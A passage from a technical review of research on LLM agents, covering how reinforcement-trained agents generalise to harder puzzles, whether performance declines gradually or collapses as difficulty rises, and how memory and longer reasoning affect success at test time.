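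Their agent is a small neural network that chooses operations for a separate language model, such as splitting a list, summing the parts, merging the results, undoing the last step or stopping. To save money, the experimenters simulated the language model. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 problems at each level of difficulty and used its success rate as the simulated model's chance of success. They trained agents on five tasks, including adding up lists, sorting them and counting the countries named in a text.

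The agents solved an average of 94% of problems at the training levels and 75% across all levels tested. The second figure includes the training levels, so the success rate on harder problems must have been below 75%. As the problems grew beyond the training range, the agents used more operations and split the work into more parts. Riesen and von Niederhäusern take this as a sign of generalisation, and this approach gave much better results than asking the model for the whole answer at once.

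The agent received a number for the problem's difficulty and could see whether its last scored operation had succeeded, so it knew when to undo a mistake. Language agents often lack both advantages. The method also depends on dividing the problem into parts. TextCraft allows this, since an agent can craft one ingredient at a time. Sokoban is harder to divide because moving one box can block another's route.

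### Which training environments carry over best

The choice of training environment may also affect how much of what an agent learns carries over. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one environment at a time and tested it in others. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, one-box Sokoban and SciWorld, a text simulation of a science laboratory. This tests transfer to new environments, not to harder instances.

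Training raised success in the training environment by 20 to 61 percentage points, but lowered it in 16 of 18 tests in other environments. Xi and colleagues found small average gains in new environments, so whether training helps or hurts there seems to depend on the model and the set-up. In both studies, agents gained far more on average in their training environment than in the others.

Among agents that started from the same version of the model, the one trained in SciWorld kept the most skill in other environments, followed by those trained in Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. To explain this order, Liu and colleagues point to how much text the agent must read at each step and how long a plan it needs. SciWorld and Sokoban score fairly high on both. WebShop has long pages but needs shorter plans, and ALFWorld has the shortest descriptions. Realism doesn't explain the order, because Sokoban,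 an abstract puzzle, ranked above ALFWorld, which simulates a home.

Four environments are too few to establish either cause, so Liu and colleagues tested the first cause directly. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant text to the agent's observations, such as a remark that the wall is blue, but left the tasks unchanged. Based on the individual scores, the six agents' combined scores in unseen environments rose by 6% to 33%. The paper gives higher percentages for three of the agents, which don't match those scores. Two agents did slightly worse in Sokoban.

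The experiment supports the idea that agents benefit from learning to pick out what matters. It doesn't show whether training on longer plans helps, which is more relevant to harder instances, because Liu and colleagues didn't vary plan length. They saw no easy way to do so without changing the task.

### New skills or more reliable old ones

An agent trained on easier instances may succeed on harder ones for two reasons. It may have learned to combine skills it already had into a longer solution that it could not produce before, which researchers call composing skills. Or training may have made it more likely to produce a solution that it could already find occasionally, which is known as sharpening. Sharpening can only help with instances that the untrained model sometimes solves, while composing could keep working as instances become more complicated.

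Sharpening alone could explain most of Xi and colleagues' results. The untrained 7B model averaged between 10 and 48 on the hard test tasks, so it could already complete some of them. Training could have raised those scores just by making the model's good attempts more common.

One way to tell the two apart is to give the untrained model many independent attempts. If it eventually solves as many instances as the trained agent, training probably made it more reliable at what it could already do. Chen and colleagues cite Yue and colleagues (2025), who found this pattern in models that give a single response without acting in an environment. The trained models did better with one try, but the untrained ones overtook them when both had many tries.

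The agents in *AgentGym-RL* show a milder version. On a single attempt in SciWorld, the untrained 7B model solved 1.5% of tasks and the trained one solved 50.5%. With 64 attempts, the trained model's advantage shrank to about 7%. Some narrowing is expected, since a model with a 1.5% chance of solving each task per attempt would solve 62% of them at least once in 64 attempts. Much of the gain therefore looks like sharpening. The trained model stayed ahead, but more attempts might have closed the gap.

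Reinforcement learning can reduce the number of instances an agent can solve. On the small Sokoban boards, Chen and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning raised the 1.5B model's success on a single attempt from 16.3% to 25.6%. But the share of boards it solved at least once in eight independent attempts fell from 47.3% to 34.0%. The model had become more consistent on some boards but had lost the variety that let it solve others. In ALFWorld and WebShop, both measures rose.

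Chen and colleagues think the cause is the model's difficulty in reading Sokoban boards. Each cell holds one of only seven symbols, but the model was about as uncertain about a board's text as if it were choosing among 164 equally likely options. Adding coordinates to the prompt reduced this number to about 20, and success on a single attempt after reinforcement learning rose to 52.7%. With the full SPA method, single-attempt success reached 59.8% and success within eight attempts reached 69.5%, compared with 47.3% for the untrained model.

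In one Sokoban run, the share of boards the agent solved at least once in up to 1,024 attempts also rose over the first 400 training steps, though it fell later. Sharpening alone can't easily explain a rise at so many attempts, which suggests that the agent learned to solve boards it could almost never solve before. However, these boards were the size it trained on, and the gain didn't carry over to the large boards with two boxes.

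TextCraft is well suited to testing for composing, since a deep recipe consists of shallow ones. The jump at depth three from 0% for the untrained model to 72% for the trained agent is consistent with composing, but the 0% comes from one round of 25 tasks. The untrained model might have solved some of them with a few hundred attempts, and the trained agent may have practised on recipes just as deep. A convincing test would train an agent only on items of depth one and two, then compare it at depth three with an untrained model that gets many more attempts.

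## Gradual and sudden decline as difficulty rises

An agent that solves nearly all easy instances of a task and almost no hard ones may decline gradually or suddenly in between. In a gradual decline, its success rate falls steadily as difficulty rises. In a sudden decline, the rate stays roughly level over a range of difficulties, then drops to near zero within one or two levels. Testing on slightly harder instances gives a developer some warning of a gradual decline, but before a sudden one, the same tests show little change in success.

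Telling a gradual decline from a sudden one requires closely spaced difficulty levels and enough instances at each. Studies of trained agents rarely have both. Chen and colleagues tested their Sokoban agent at only one harder setting, and the TextCraft scores cover four recipe depths, with just three tasks at the deepest.

An average over many instances can also hide sudden declines. Suppose an agent reliably solves some Sokoban layouts with up to three boxes, others with up to four and others with up to five, but always fails when a layout has more boxes than that layout's limit. Its success rate falls suddenly on each layout, but the average across layouts falls gradually. Repeated attempts at the same instances would reveal this, because the agent would solve each one almost always or almost never.

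### How a constant error rate can look like a cliff

The simplest model of decline assumes that an agent gets every step right with the same probability $p$, that the steps are independent, and that a single error ruins the attempt. It then completes a task of $n$ steps with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n.$$

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find the longest task that an agent can complete with a given probability $s$:

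$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. Raising its accuracy per step to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, increases that length tenfold, to about 693 steps.

The table shows how often an agent would complete Tower of Hanoi, which takes $2^n - 1$ moves for $n$ disks, at each of these two reliability levels.

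| Disks | Moves | 99% of moves right | 99.9% of moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 2% |

Success declines along a smooth exponential curve as the number of moves increases. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so success drops suddenly when plotted against the number of disks. The agent itself does not change where this drop begins, and a more reliable agent reaches the drop a few disks later.

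The model makes two testable predictions. First, adding a disk should roughly square the success rate. An agent that solves seven disks 90% of the time should solve eight about 81% of the time and nine about 66%. If it never solves eight, compounding errors can't be the whole explanation. Second, the chance of making the first error at, say, move 20 should be the same whether the puzzle has six disks or ten. If first errors come earlier in larger puzzles, the extra disks make each move less reliable.

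Many environments let an agent recover from mistakes, which the model does not allow for. A Sokoban player who takes a wrong turn can walk back, and a TextCraft agent that fetches the wrong ingredient can fetch another. If an agent repairs some of its mistakes, its success rate will fall more slowly than $p^n$, at least until it runs out of steps.

### What could cause a real break

A limit on steps or text produces the sharpest decline. However reliable an agent is, it can't finish a task that takes 51 turns if it is allowed only 50. If such a limit is the cause, failed attempts will end at the limit, as many did in the altered office tasks of Jing and colleagues. Raising the limit will also shift the sudden decline to a higher difficulty.

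An agent may also stop with most of its budget unused. The curve can look the same, but the failed attempts will be short and correct up to the point where the agent stopped. If the agent finishes correctly when the experimenter asks it to continue from there, it was already able to carry out the solution.

Another possible cause is a strategy that works on small instances but fails on larger ones. In Sokoban, an agent might push each box to the nearest target, which works until one box blocks another's route. It would then make the same kind of mistake on every attempt, even when the solution is short. A good test is to compare boards that the simple strategy can solve with boards that it can't, keeping solution length equal.

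Irreversible moves can also cause a sudden decline, because a single mistake on a crowded board may make it unsolvable. A solver program can check the position after each move to find the one that did this. Giving the agent an undo command would then show how much of the decline comes from such moves.

An agent's mistake stays in the context it reads before its next action, which can make further mistakes more likely. The error rate then rises during an attempt. To test for this, an experimenter can replace the agent's past errors with correct entries and see whether its later steps improve.

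### The collapse of reasoning models on puzzles

The best-known report of a sudden decline is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), by researchers at Apple. The paper tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Each model attempted every level of difficulty 25 times, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

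There were four puzzles. Besides Tower of Hanoi, they were:

- Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers on a line must swap sides by sliding or jumping into a single gap
- River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own is present
- Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a target pattern

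The model wrote its whole list of moves in one answer, and a simulator checked them in order. One illegal move meant failure.

On every puzzle, accuracy fell as difficulty rose and eventually reached about zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles got harder, but near the collapse they wrote shorter ones, even though most were far below the token limit. This shortening was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

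A constant error rate could explain part of the Hanoi result. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of its eight-disk attempts and collapsed at nine disks. Squaring 18% gives about 3%, and at that rate 25 attempts would all fail about 43% of the time.

The positions of the first errors fit the simple model less well. With 12 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50, yet with ten disks it got past move 100. It was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but with eight disks its first error typically came around moves 40 to 50. The first 31 moves of the shortest eight-disk solution are the same as the five-disk solution, apart from which peg the disks go to. If the error rate per move were constant and half the eight-disk attempts had failed by move 50, only about 65% of the five-disk attempts would have succeeded. Claude was therefore less reliable either on later moves or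 on all moves of the larger puzzle.

The number of moves required was also a poor guide to which puzzles a model could solve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete the 31 moves of the five-disk Tower of Hanoi but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing solutions may be rarer in the training data.

Another test put a solution algorithm in the prompt, and the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same difficulty. The paper takes this as evidence that the models have trouble carrying out steps as well as finding them. This is more convincing for Tower of Hanoi than for Checker Jumping, where the algorithm was a brute-force search that tries moves and backtracks, so following it could take many more steps than the solution. Even for Tower of Hanoi, the models probably already knew the standard algorithm, in which case the prompt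 added little.

### The replies

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), published the same month, pointed out that some River Crossing instances had no solution. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three, yet the models received a zero for failing. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these instances in a revised version and noted that most models had already collapsed at three pairs, which can be solved.

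Lawsen also argued that models cut their answers short to save space, and quoted a Hanoi answer that broke off with a remark about not making it too long. But at about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution fits within 64,000 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledged that most models collapsed well before that. Stopping early also can't explain an illegal move at move 50, because a model that only stops too soon leaves a correct but unfinished list.

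Some critics blamed the collapse on the random sampling of words, which gives a long answer many chances to go wrong. Shojaee and colleagues therefore ran DeepSeek-R1 with sampling turned off. The model did slightly worse, collapsing at eight disks instead of nine. This makes sampling an unlikely cause, but errors can still compound without it, because the word a model rates most likely can be wrong.

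When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 did very well, though in a small number of trials. Knowing the rule is different from carrying out 32,767 moves without a mistake. If the harness lets an agent run code, the program may be all it needs, but an agent that must choose every move itself still has to do so reliably.

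In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last moves had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. They conclude that the difficulty comes from the structure of the puzzle, not the length of the answer.

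Their result rules out the length of a single answer as the only cause, but the model still had to make 255 correct moves. If it got each move right 99% of the time, it would complete all 255 only 8% of the time. With ten attempts at each size, there would be a 45% chance that all ten failed. The collapse could therefore still come from compounding errors.

In another version, two copies of the model took turns to move and had to work out the current position from the latest moves. The pair began to struggle at four disks. In most attempts they made only legal moves but kept moving disks back and forth without making progress.

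The River Crossing results changed much more. With a boat for four, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across. This can be done with a simple routine in which two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the process repeats. The routine takes 197 crossings and keeps every actor with their own agent. The hardest setting was five pairs with a boat for three, where the routine doesn't work and very few solutions exist. In this puzzle, success depended far more on whether an easy strategy existed than on the length of the solution.

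Two of the original findings still hold after these replies. Leading reasoning models from early 2025 made illegal Hanoi moves at around seven to nine disks, even though they had plenty of output tokens left. They also tended to write less as they approached collapse, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw the same in Gemini 2.5 Pro when it solved the puzzle in short stages. The River Crossing results for six or more pairs do not hold. The findings also do not establish a fixed limit on what such models can do, because a modest gain in reliability would move the Hanoi collapse by several disks.

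### Puzzles that decline in different ways

BeyondBench, a later study by Srivastava and colleagues, covered more puzzles and more models. It tested 101 models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 44 kinds of generated problem. Accuracy on arithmetic and sorting fell gradually as problems grew. On Sudoku and N-Queens (placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another), accuracy stayed high at first and then dropped sharply. Models solved 80% to 90% of four-by-four Sudokus but fewer than 10% of nine-by-nine ones. Most open-weight models could solve Tower of Hanoi with three to five disks but failed completely with six or more.

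Some problems got only a little harder as they grew, or even got easier. In cryptarithmetic, where each letter in a sum stands for a digit, the accuracy of a GPT-OSS model rose from 78% to 90% as the words got longer. Longer words add constraints, which can narrow the search. In graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours, the same model's accuracy fell from 100% to 77% as the number of points rose from 12 to 40.

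Srivastava and colleagues tried to put the puzzles on comparable scales of difficulty. For Tower of Hanoi, they used the base-2 logarithm of the number of moves, which is almost exactly the number of disks. Each step on that scale still doubles the number of moves, so a constant error rate per move can look like a sudden drop in accuracy. The two Sudoku sizes have 16 and 81 cells, a gap wide enough that accuracy could have fallen gradually between them.

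They also propose that sudden declines begin when the number of reasoning steps reaches about 0.7 times the base-2 logarithm of the model's context length, or about 12 steps for a context of 128,000 tokens. This can't be a general limit, because in one of their examples Qwen3-4B made 22 correct moves on a seven-disk puzzle and its thinking version made 89. The thinking version then stopped to look for a better solution, explored three alternatives and lost track of where the disks were. In a wider analysis of failed attempts, about 88% of the reasoning models' self-corrections introduced new errors.

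In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six reasoning models on nine puzzles, including Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and Tower of Hanoi. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and Qwen Plus. Accuracy was high on easy instances but fell quickly, often by more than 50%, once difficulty passed a point that varied by puzzle.

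Utsho and colleagues define the point of collapse as the difficulty at which accuracy falls fastest:

$$\lambda^* = \arg\max_{\lambda} \left| \frac{d\,\mathrm{Acc}(\lambda)}{d\lambda} \right|.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the difficulty setting and $\mathrm{Acc}(\lambda)$ is the accuracy at that setting. This formula locates the steepest part of a curve but can't show that the decline is sudden, since gradual declines also have a steepest part. By this formula, an agent that gets 99% of its Hanoi moves right would collapse between six and seven disks, where its success rate drops from 53% to 28%.

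They expected a model that follows an algorithm to decline gradually, and one that relies on familiar patterns to collapse. But they also note that small errors compound into a sharp collapse in Tower of Hanoi. A model that follows the right algorithm but makes occasional mistakes would therefore produce the curve they associate with pattern matching, so the shape of the curve alone can't show how a model solves the puzzle.

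### Errors over many turns

Most of these experiments tested reasoning models that wrote out a solution without acting in an environment. An agent sees the result of each action, which can help it catch mistakes, but its context also fills with a record of what it has done. Sinha and colleagues studied the effect of that record in September 2025, using a task that needed no planning.

Each model received a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. On every turn, it received a word and had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would have taken about 69 turns to fall to 50%.

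Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that a long context itself reduces accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but past errors still lowered their accuracy.

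This is direct evidence that errors can cause further errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning rewarded them for correct answers instead of likely continuations of the text, or because the harness removed their earlier reasoning from the context. Removing earlier turns also helped the models that did not reason, so changing the harness can help even without new training.

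Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn and still be right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Models from the same year differ so widely that any threshold can quickly go out of date. The task is much simpler than most agent work, but Sinha and colleagues report that past errors also cause many failures in ALFWorld and WebShop.

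Lengthening a task may also make its early steps harder, even before any mistake. In November 2026, Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* tested this with chains of simple arithmetic. Each step multiplied the previous result by one number from a list and added another. The first 24 steps of a 48-step task were identical to a complete 24-step task, so any difference in accuracy on those steps had to come from the rest of the task.

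In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 (72%) when it continued to step 48. For gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps than when it had 48.

Much of the difference came from the longer lists in the prompt. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the long lists but asked only for the first 24 results, accuracy fell by nearly as much as it did in the full 48-step task, although the longer lists added only 144 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half the effect. Restarting Qwen3-8B at step 25 with the correct intermediate result reduced its error rate on the second half to about that of a short task.

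These models also gave a single answer without acting in an environment, but the result is relevant to agents. A larger board takes up more of the prompt, so an agent may make more mistakes from the first move, even if that move is no harder in itself. Its success rate would then fall faster than $p^n$ predicts when $p$ is estimated from small boards.

### From steps to hours

Steps are difficult to count in practical work, because a task may have no obvious divisions. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by the time a person needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. METR's first study, from March 2025, used 170 tasks, mostly in software, and found that this horizon was doubling about every seven months. The best model then, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59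 minutes.

In May 2025, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that the $p^n$ model also fitted these results fairly well, with minutes in place of steps. The agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that it is equally likely to fail in every minute of human working time, provided that it has not failed already. Its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

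$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where $T_{50}$ is its 50% time horizon, which acts like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with an even chance of finishing a day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

The constant-hazard model predicts that an agent's 80% time horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated the 80% horizon at 15 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is close to the prediction given the noise in the data. People's success rate fell more slowly than the model predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. At 12 hours, which is eight half-lives, the model predicts a success rate of about 0.4%, not the 6.25% Ord gives.

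People may be better at recovering from mistakes, but the slower decline could also come from averaging over easier and harder tasks. Suppose that half of all tasks allow a 90% chance of success per hour and the other half 30%. Average success is 60% at one hour, 45% at two and 33% at four. A constant rate starting from 60% would give 36% at two hours and 13% at four. The average declines more slowly because nearly all the tasks that people still complete at four hours are the easier ones, even though the hourly chance of success on each task never changes.

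Later analysts found that AI agents' success rates also declined more slowly than a constant hazard rate predicts. In 2026 Ord concluded that the agents' hazard rate probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao proves that METR's curves can't establish this, because a mixture of easier and harder tasks can produce the same curves even if the hazard rate within each task is constant or rising.

Repeated attempts at the same task help distinguish these explanations. If the hazard rate is constant and two-hour tasks are no harder per minute than one-hour tasks, the chance that an agent succeeds in both of two independent attempts at a one-hour task should equal its chance of succeeding in one attempt at a two-hour task. If the hazard rate rises during a task, the agent is more likely to succeed in both short attempts than in the long one.

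Zhao applied this idea to two of METR's data releases and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard rate. In the first release, the results for all five models with horizons of at least 100 minutes, including o3 and GPT-5, suggested a rising rate. The second release had 228 tasks and ten models with horizons that long. Only five of the ten had enough data for the strictest comparison, and the results for three of those five suggested a rising rate. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten models' results clearly suggested a rising rate.

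Even a clear result would have two possible explanations. Agents might become more likely to fail as they work through a task, or longer tasks might be harder from the start, as in the arithmetic experiment. Final success rates can't distinguish between these explanations, however many attempts there are. Zhao recommends also checking whether an attempt is still correct at a fixed point, using tasks of different lengths that begin alike. In TextCraft, for example, an experimenter could compare how reliably an agent crafts planks when they are the goal and when they are the first step towards a beehive.

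## What counts as adapting at test time

An agent that fails a hard Sokoban board twice and solves it on the third try may have learned from its failures, or it may have been lucky. After training has ended, four things can still raise its success on an instance:

- Independent retries, in which the agent starts again with no trace of its earlier attempts
- Longer reasoning within one attempt, in which it writes more text before it commits to a move or an answer
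- Memory carried between attempts, in which it reads records or reflections from earlier attempts while its weights stay fixed
- Weight updates during testing, in which reinforcement learning continues on the test instances themselves

An agent adapts at test time when it raises its chance of solving a given board. Memory and weight updates can do this between attempts, and longer reasoning can do it within an attempt. Independent retries don't count, because the agent's chance is the same on every attempt.

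The adaptation gain measures what such a change adds. Let $P_k^{\text{linked}}$ be the share of instances that an agent solves within $k$ attempts when something carries over from one attempt to the next, and $P_k^{\text{ind}}$ the share that the same agent solves within $k$ independent attempts. Then

$$\text{adaptation gain}_k = P_k^{\text{linked}} - P_k^{\text{ind}}.$$

On the first attempt, the memory is empty and the weights are the original ones, so the two shares should be equal apart from chance, but only if both come from the same agent. If they come from agents that were trained differently, one agent's lead after three attempts may include a lead it already had after the first.

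### Why three tries can be worth little more than one

Calculating the independent share from the success rate on the first try can badly misestimate it, as the results of Jiang and colleagues show. Their best agent from ordinary reinforcement learning, trained with GiGPO, kept no memory between tries. It solved 41.6% of two-box Sokoban boards on the first try and 44.1% within three tries. If it had had the same 41.6% chance on every board, it would have failed three times in a row with probability 0.584³, or about 20%, and so solved about 80% of the boards within three tries.

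| Tries | Same chance on every board | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.6% | 41.6% |
| 2 | 65.9% | 43.6% |
| 3 | 80.1% | 44.1% |

Of the boards that the agent failed on the first try, it solved only about 3% on the second. The tries can still have been independent, because the agent's chance of success may differ from board to board. If it solves board $i$ with probability $q_i$, then

$$P_k^{\text{ind}} = \text{average over } i \text{ of } \left[1 - (1 - q_i)^k\right].$$

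For a given first-try success rate, any spread in $q_i$ lowers this figure. In one mixture that fits all three measurements, the agent always solves 33.6% of the boards, solves another 10.7% three times out of four, and never solves the other 55.7%. Other mixtures fit too, but all of them include a large group of boards that the agent almost never solves.

That group could exist because boards differ in difficulty and the agent can't solve more than half of them, or because the agent repeats itself. Suppose all boards are equally hard and each allows several plausible plans, some of which work. An agent that always picks the same plan for a given board will succeed every time on some boards and fail every time on the rest. Pass@k depends only on the values of $q_i$, so it can't distinguish an agent that lacks a working plan from one that has one but never tries it. The difference matters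 because the repetitive agent may only need something that makes it try a different plan.

The recorded moves can help separate the two causes. Jiang and colleagues measured variety by sampling several attempts at each instance and grouping identical ones. Attempts varied less after reinforcement learning than before it, which suggests that repetition played a part. The untrained model also made better use of its tries. Its success rate rose from 6.8% with one try to 12.9% with several, compared with the 19% expected if every board were equally likely to be solved. The lower sampling temperature in testing (0.7, against 1.0 in training) may have added to the repetition by making the model's choices less random. Raising the temperature on the failed boards would show whether the agent has other plans that work.

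When the same agent could remember its earlier attempts, it solved 47.9% of the boards within three tries, so its adaptation gain was 3.8 percentage points (47.9 − 44.1). Comparing 47.9% with the calculated 80% instead would have made memory seem extremely harmful. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 512 boards. If the test was that size, the gain is about 20 boards and could be due to chance.

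### Controls for memory

A repetitive agent can also gain from memory for a trivial reason. Any new text in the prompt changes the probabilities of its next moves, so it may try a different plan even if it makes no use of what the text says. Writing a reflection also gives it extra time to think. To separate these effects, an experimenter can change what the memory holds and keep everything else the same:

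- Resetting the memory before each attempt gives the independent baseline.
- Notes from another instance, of similar length, change the prompt and may contain good general advice, such as keeping boxes out of corners. They contain nothing specific to the current board. If they help as much as the agent's own notes, the agent isn't learning about the board.
- Shuffling the recorded moves keeps the same words but hides which move led to which result. In Sokoban this should ruin most of the record, because a plan is a sequence. In MineSweeper it should do less damage, because a mine stays in the same cell whatever the order of the clicks.

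The best measure of what the agent learned about the board is the difference in its performance with its own notes and with notes from another board. The 3.8-point gain is the difference between having memory and having none, so it may also include the effects of a changed prompt and extra thinking.

### Remembering a mine and correcting a plan

Suppose the agent hits a mine in row 6, column 2 of a MineSweeper board whose mines stay in the same places between attempts. After a safe first click, there are 6,545 ways to place three mines among the other 35 cells, but only 561 of these put a mine in row 6, column 2. The agent can also reopen the cells that proved safe and see the same numbers again. If it remembers everything and fails only by hitting mines, it will start its third attempt knowing where two of the three mines are.

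*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* defines in-context learning as acting on the history of earlier attempts at a task whose rules stay the same, without any change to the agent's weights. Remembering where a mine is counts as adaptation under this definition and is included in the adaptation gain. But it is a modest skill, and a few lines of code that block known mines would give any agent the same benefit. A useful baseline would therefore be an agent without memory whose harness blocks every cell where it has already hit a mine. Any gain beyond that would show that the agent did more than avoid repeating a mistake, for example by drawing new conclusions from numbers revealed earlier.

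This benefit shrinks as boards get harder. Finding one of $m$ mines among 35 cells divides the number of possible layouts by $35/m$, which is about 12 with three mines and 7 with five. After two failures on a five-mine board, three mines are still unknown.

Other games require more than recall. In the rock-paper-scissors game used in the same paper, the agent has to infer how often its opponent plays each move. In its version of blackjack, the agent has to infer which cards the deck contains. These hidden facts stay the same from one attempt to the next, but the situations change, so the agent can't win just by replaying a recorded sequence. The paper also defines a measure of learning over $T$ attempts, called in-context regret:

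$$\text{Reg}_T = T \cdot J^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{e=1}^{T} G^{(e)}\right].$$

$J^*$ is the expected score of the best possible policy on one attempt, and $G^{(e)}$ is the agent's score on attempt $e$. Regret is low if the agent learns quickly or plays well from the start, so this measure needs a comparison without memory too.

The whole board is visible in Sokoban, so a failed attempt reveals only planning mistakes, which a perfect planner would have avoided. The record of the attempt may still help a small language model, because it shows where the boxes ended up, which the model may have predicted incorrectly. In the reflection prompt, the agent receives the starting board, the moves and the final board, with instructions to find its mistakes and write a better plan.

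Much of this work can be done without a failed attempt. An experimenter could have the agent write, criticise and revise a plan before its first move, using as many tokens as a failed attempt and a reflection would take. If this raised first-try success as much as memory raises later success, the benefit would come from longer reasoning and not from experience. Memory added 5.3 points for the GiGPO agent in MineSweeper, where part of the board is hidden, and 3.8 in Sokoban. These gains are too close to show whether hidden information makes memory more useful.

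### Trial and error within one response

A model that reasons at length can use trial and error within a single response, writing down a possible answer, checking it, rejecting it and trying another. In June 2025, Setlur, Yang and colleagues trained models to do this in *e3*, so that accuracy would keep rising when a model could write more tokens than its training had allowed. Most open reasoning models at the time gained almost nothing on AIME 2025, a difficult American school mathematics competition, when the limit rose from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens.

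The recipe relies on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one. One example is Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. Finding the equation takes search, but checking it takes simple arithmetic. If each guess fails with probability $p$, guesses are independent and the model always recognises a correct one, its chance of success within $k$ guesses is

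$$P(\text{success}) = 1 - p^k.$$

If each guess fails with probability $p = 0.9$, a single guess is right 10% of the time, and at least one of 20 independent guesses is right 88% of the time. Extra guesses help little if the model can't check them, because it has no reliable way to choose which one to submit. Multiplying two five-digit numbers is closer to this case, since checking the product takes about as much work as finding it.

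Setlur and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B on Countdown and multiplication. In Countdown, models trained with limits of 512 to 1,024 tokens kept improving when allowed 8 to 16 times as many. In multiplication, raising the limit 16-fold improved accuracy by no more than 2%. The extra tokens did help in multiplication when the researchers first taught the model to check its intermediate steps.

The second part of the recipe is to learn from wrong answers. When an answer is wrong, reinforcement learning lowers the probability of every token in it, including the one that ends the response. The model becomes more likely to continue past that point, perhaps with another check. If continuing leads to a correct answer, the reward reinforces the longer search. When Setlur and colleagues removed the updates from wrong answers, response length and the number of checks levelled off.

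The third part is a curriculum that raises the difficulty and the token limit together. They sorted mathematics problems into easy, medium and hard groups, using a 32B model's accuracy on them, and found problems with each simpler approach:

- With a limit of 4,000 tokens, even on easy problems, the model learned to stop early and gained nothing when the limit rose from 8,000 to 32,000.
- With a limit of 16,000, training was less stable. The resulting model did worse at 16,000 tokens than one trained at 8,000.
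- With hard problems in the mix at 8,000, the limit cut off long searches that might have succeeded, so the model learned to give shorter answers.

At 8,000 tokens, training on easy problems alone led to better results on AIME 2025 at 32,000 tokens than training on all three groups, even though AIME problems resemble the hard group. The final recipe trains on easy problems at 8,000 tokens, then on medium and hard ones at 16,000. At each stage, a rule of thumb sets the limit:

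$$B^* = \min\left\{B \geq B_0 : J(2B) \leq \kappa \, J(B)\right\}.$$

Here $J(B)$ is the current model's accuracy on the new stage's problems with a limit of $B$ tokens, and $B_0$ is a reasonable minimum limit, such as the model's average response length. With $\kappa = 1.2$, the rule gives the smallest limit at which doubling the tokens raises accuracy by at most a fifth. In Countdown, the model first trained on problems with three or four numbers with a limit of 256 tokens, and the rule then gave a limit of 1,024 tokens for problems with seven numbers.

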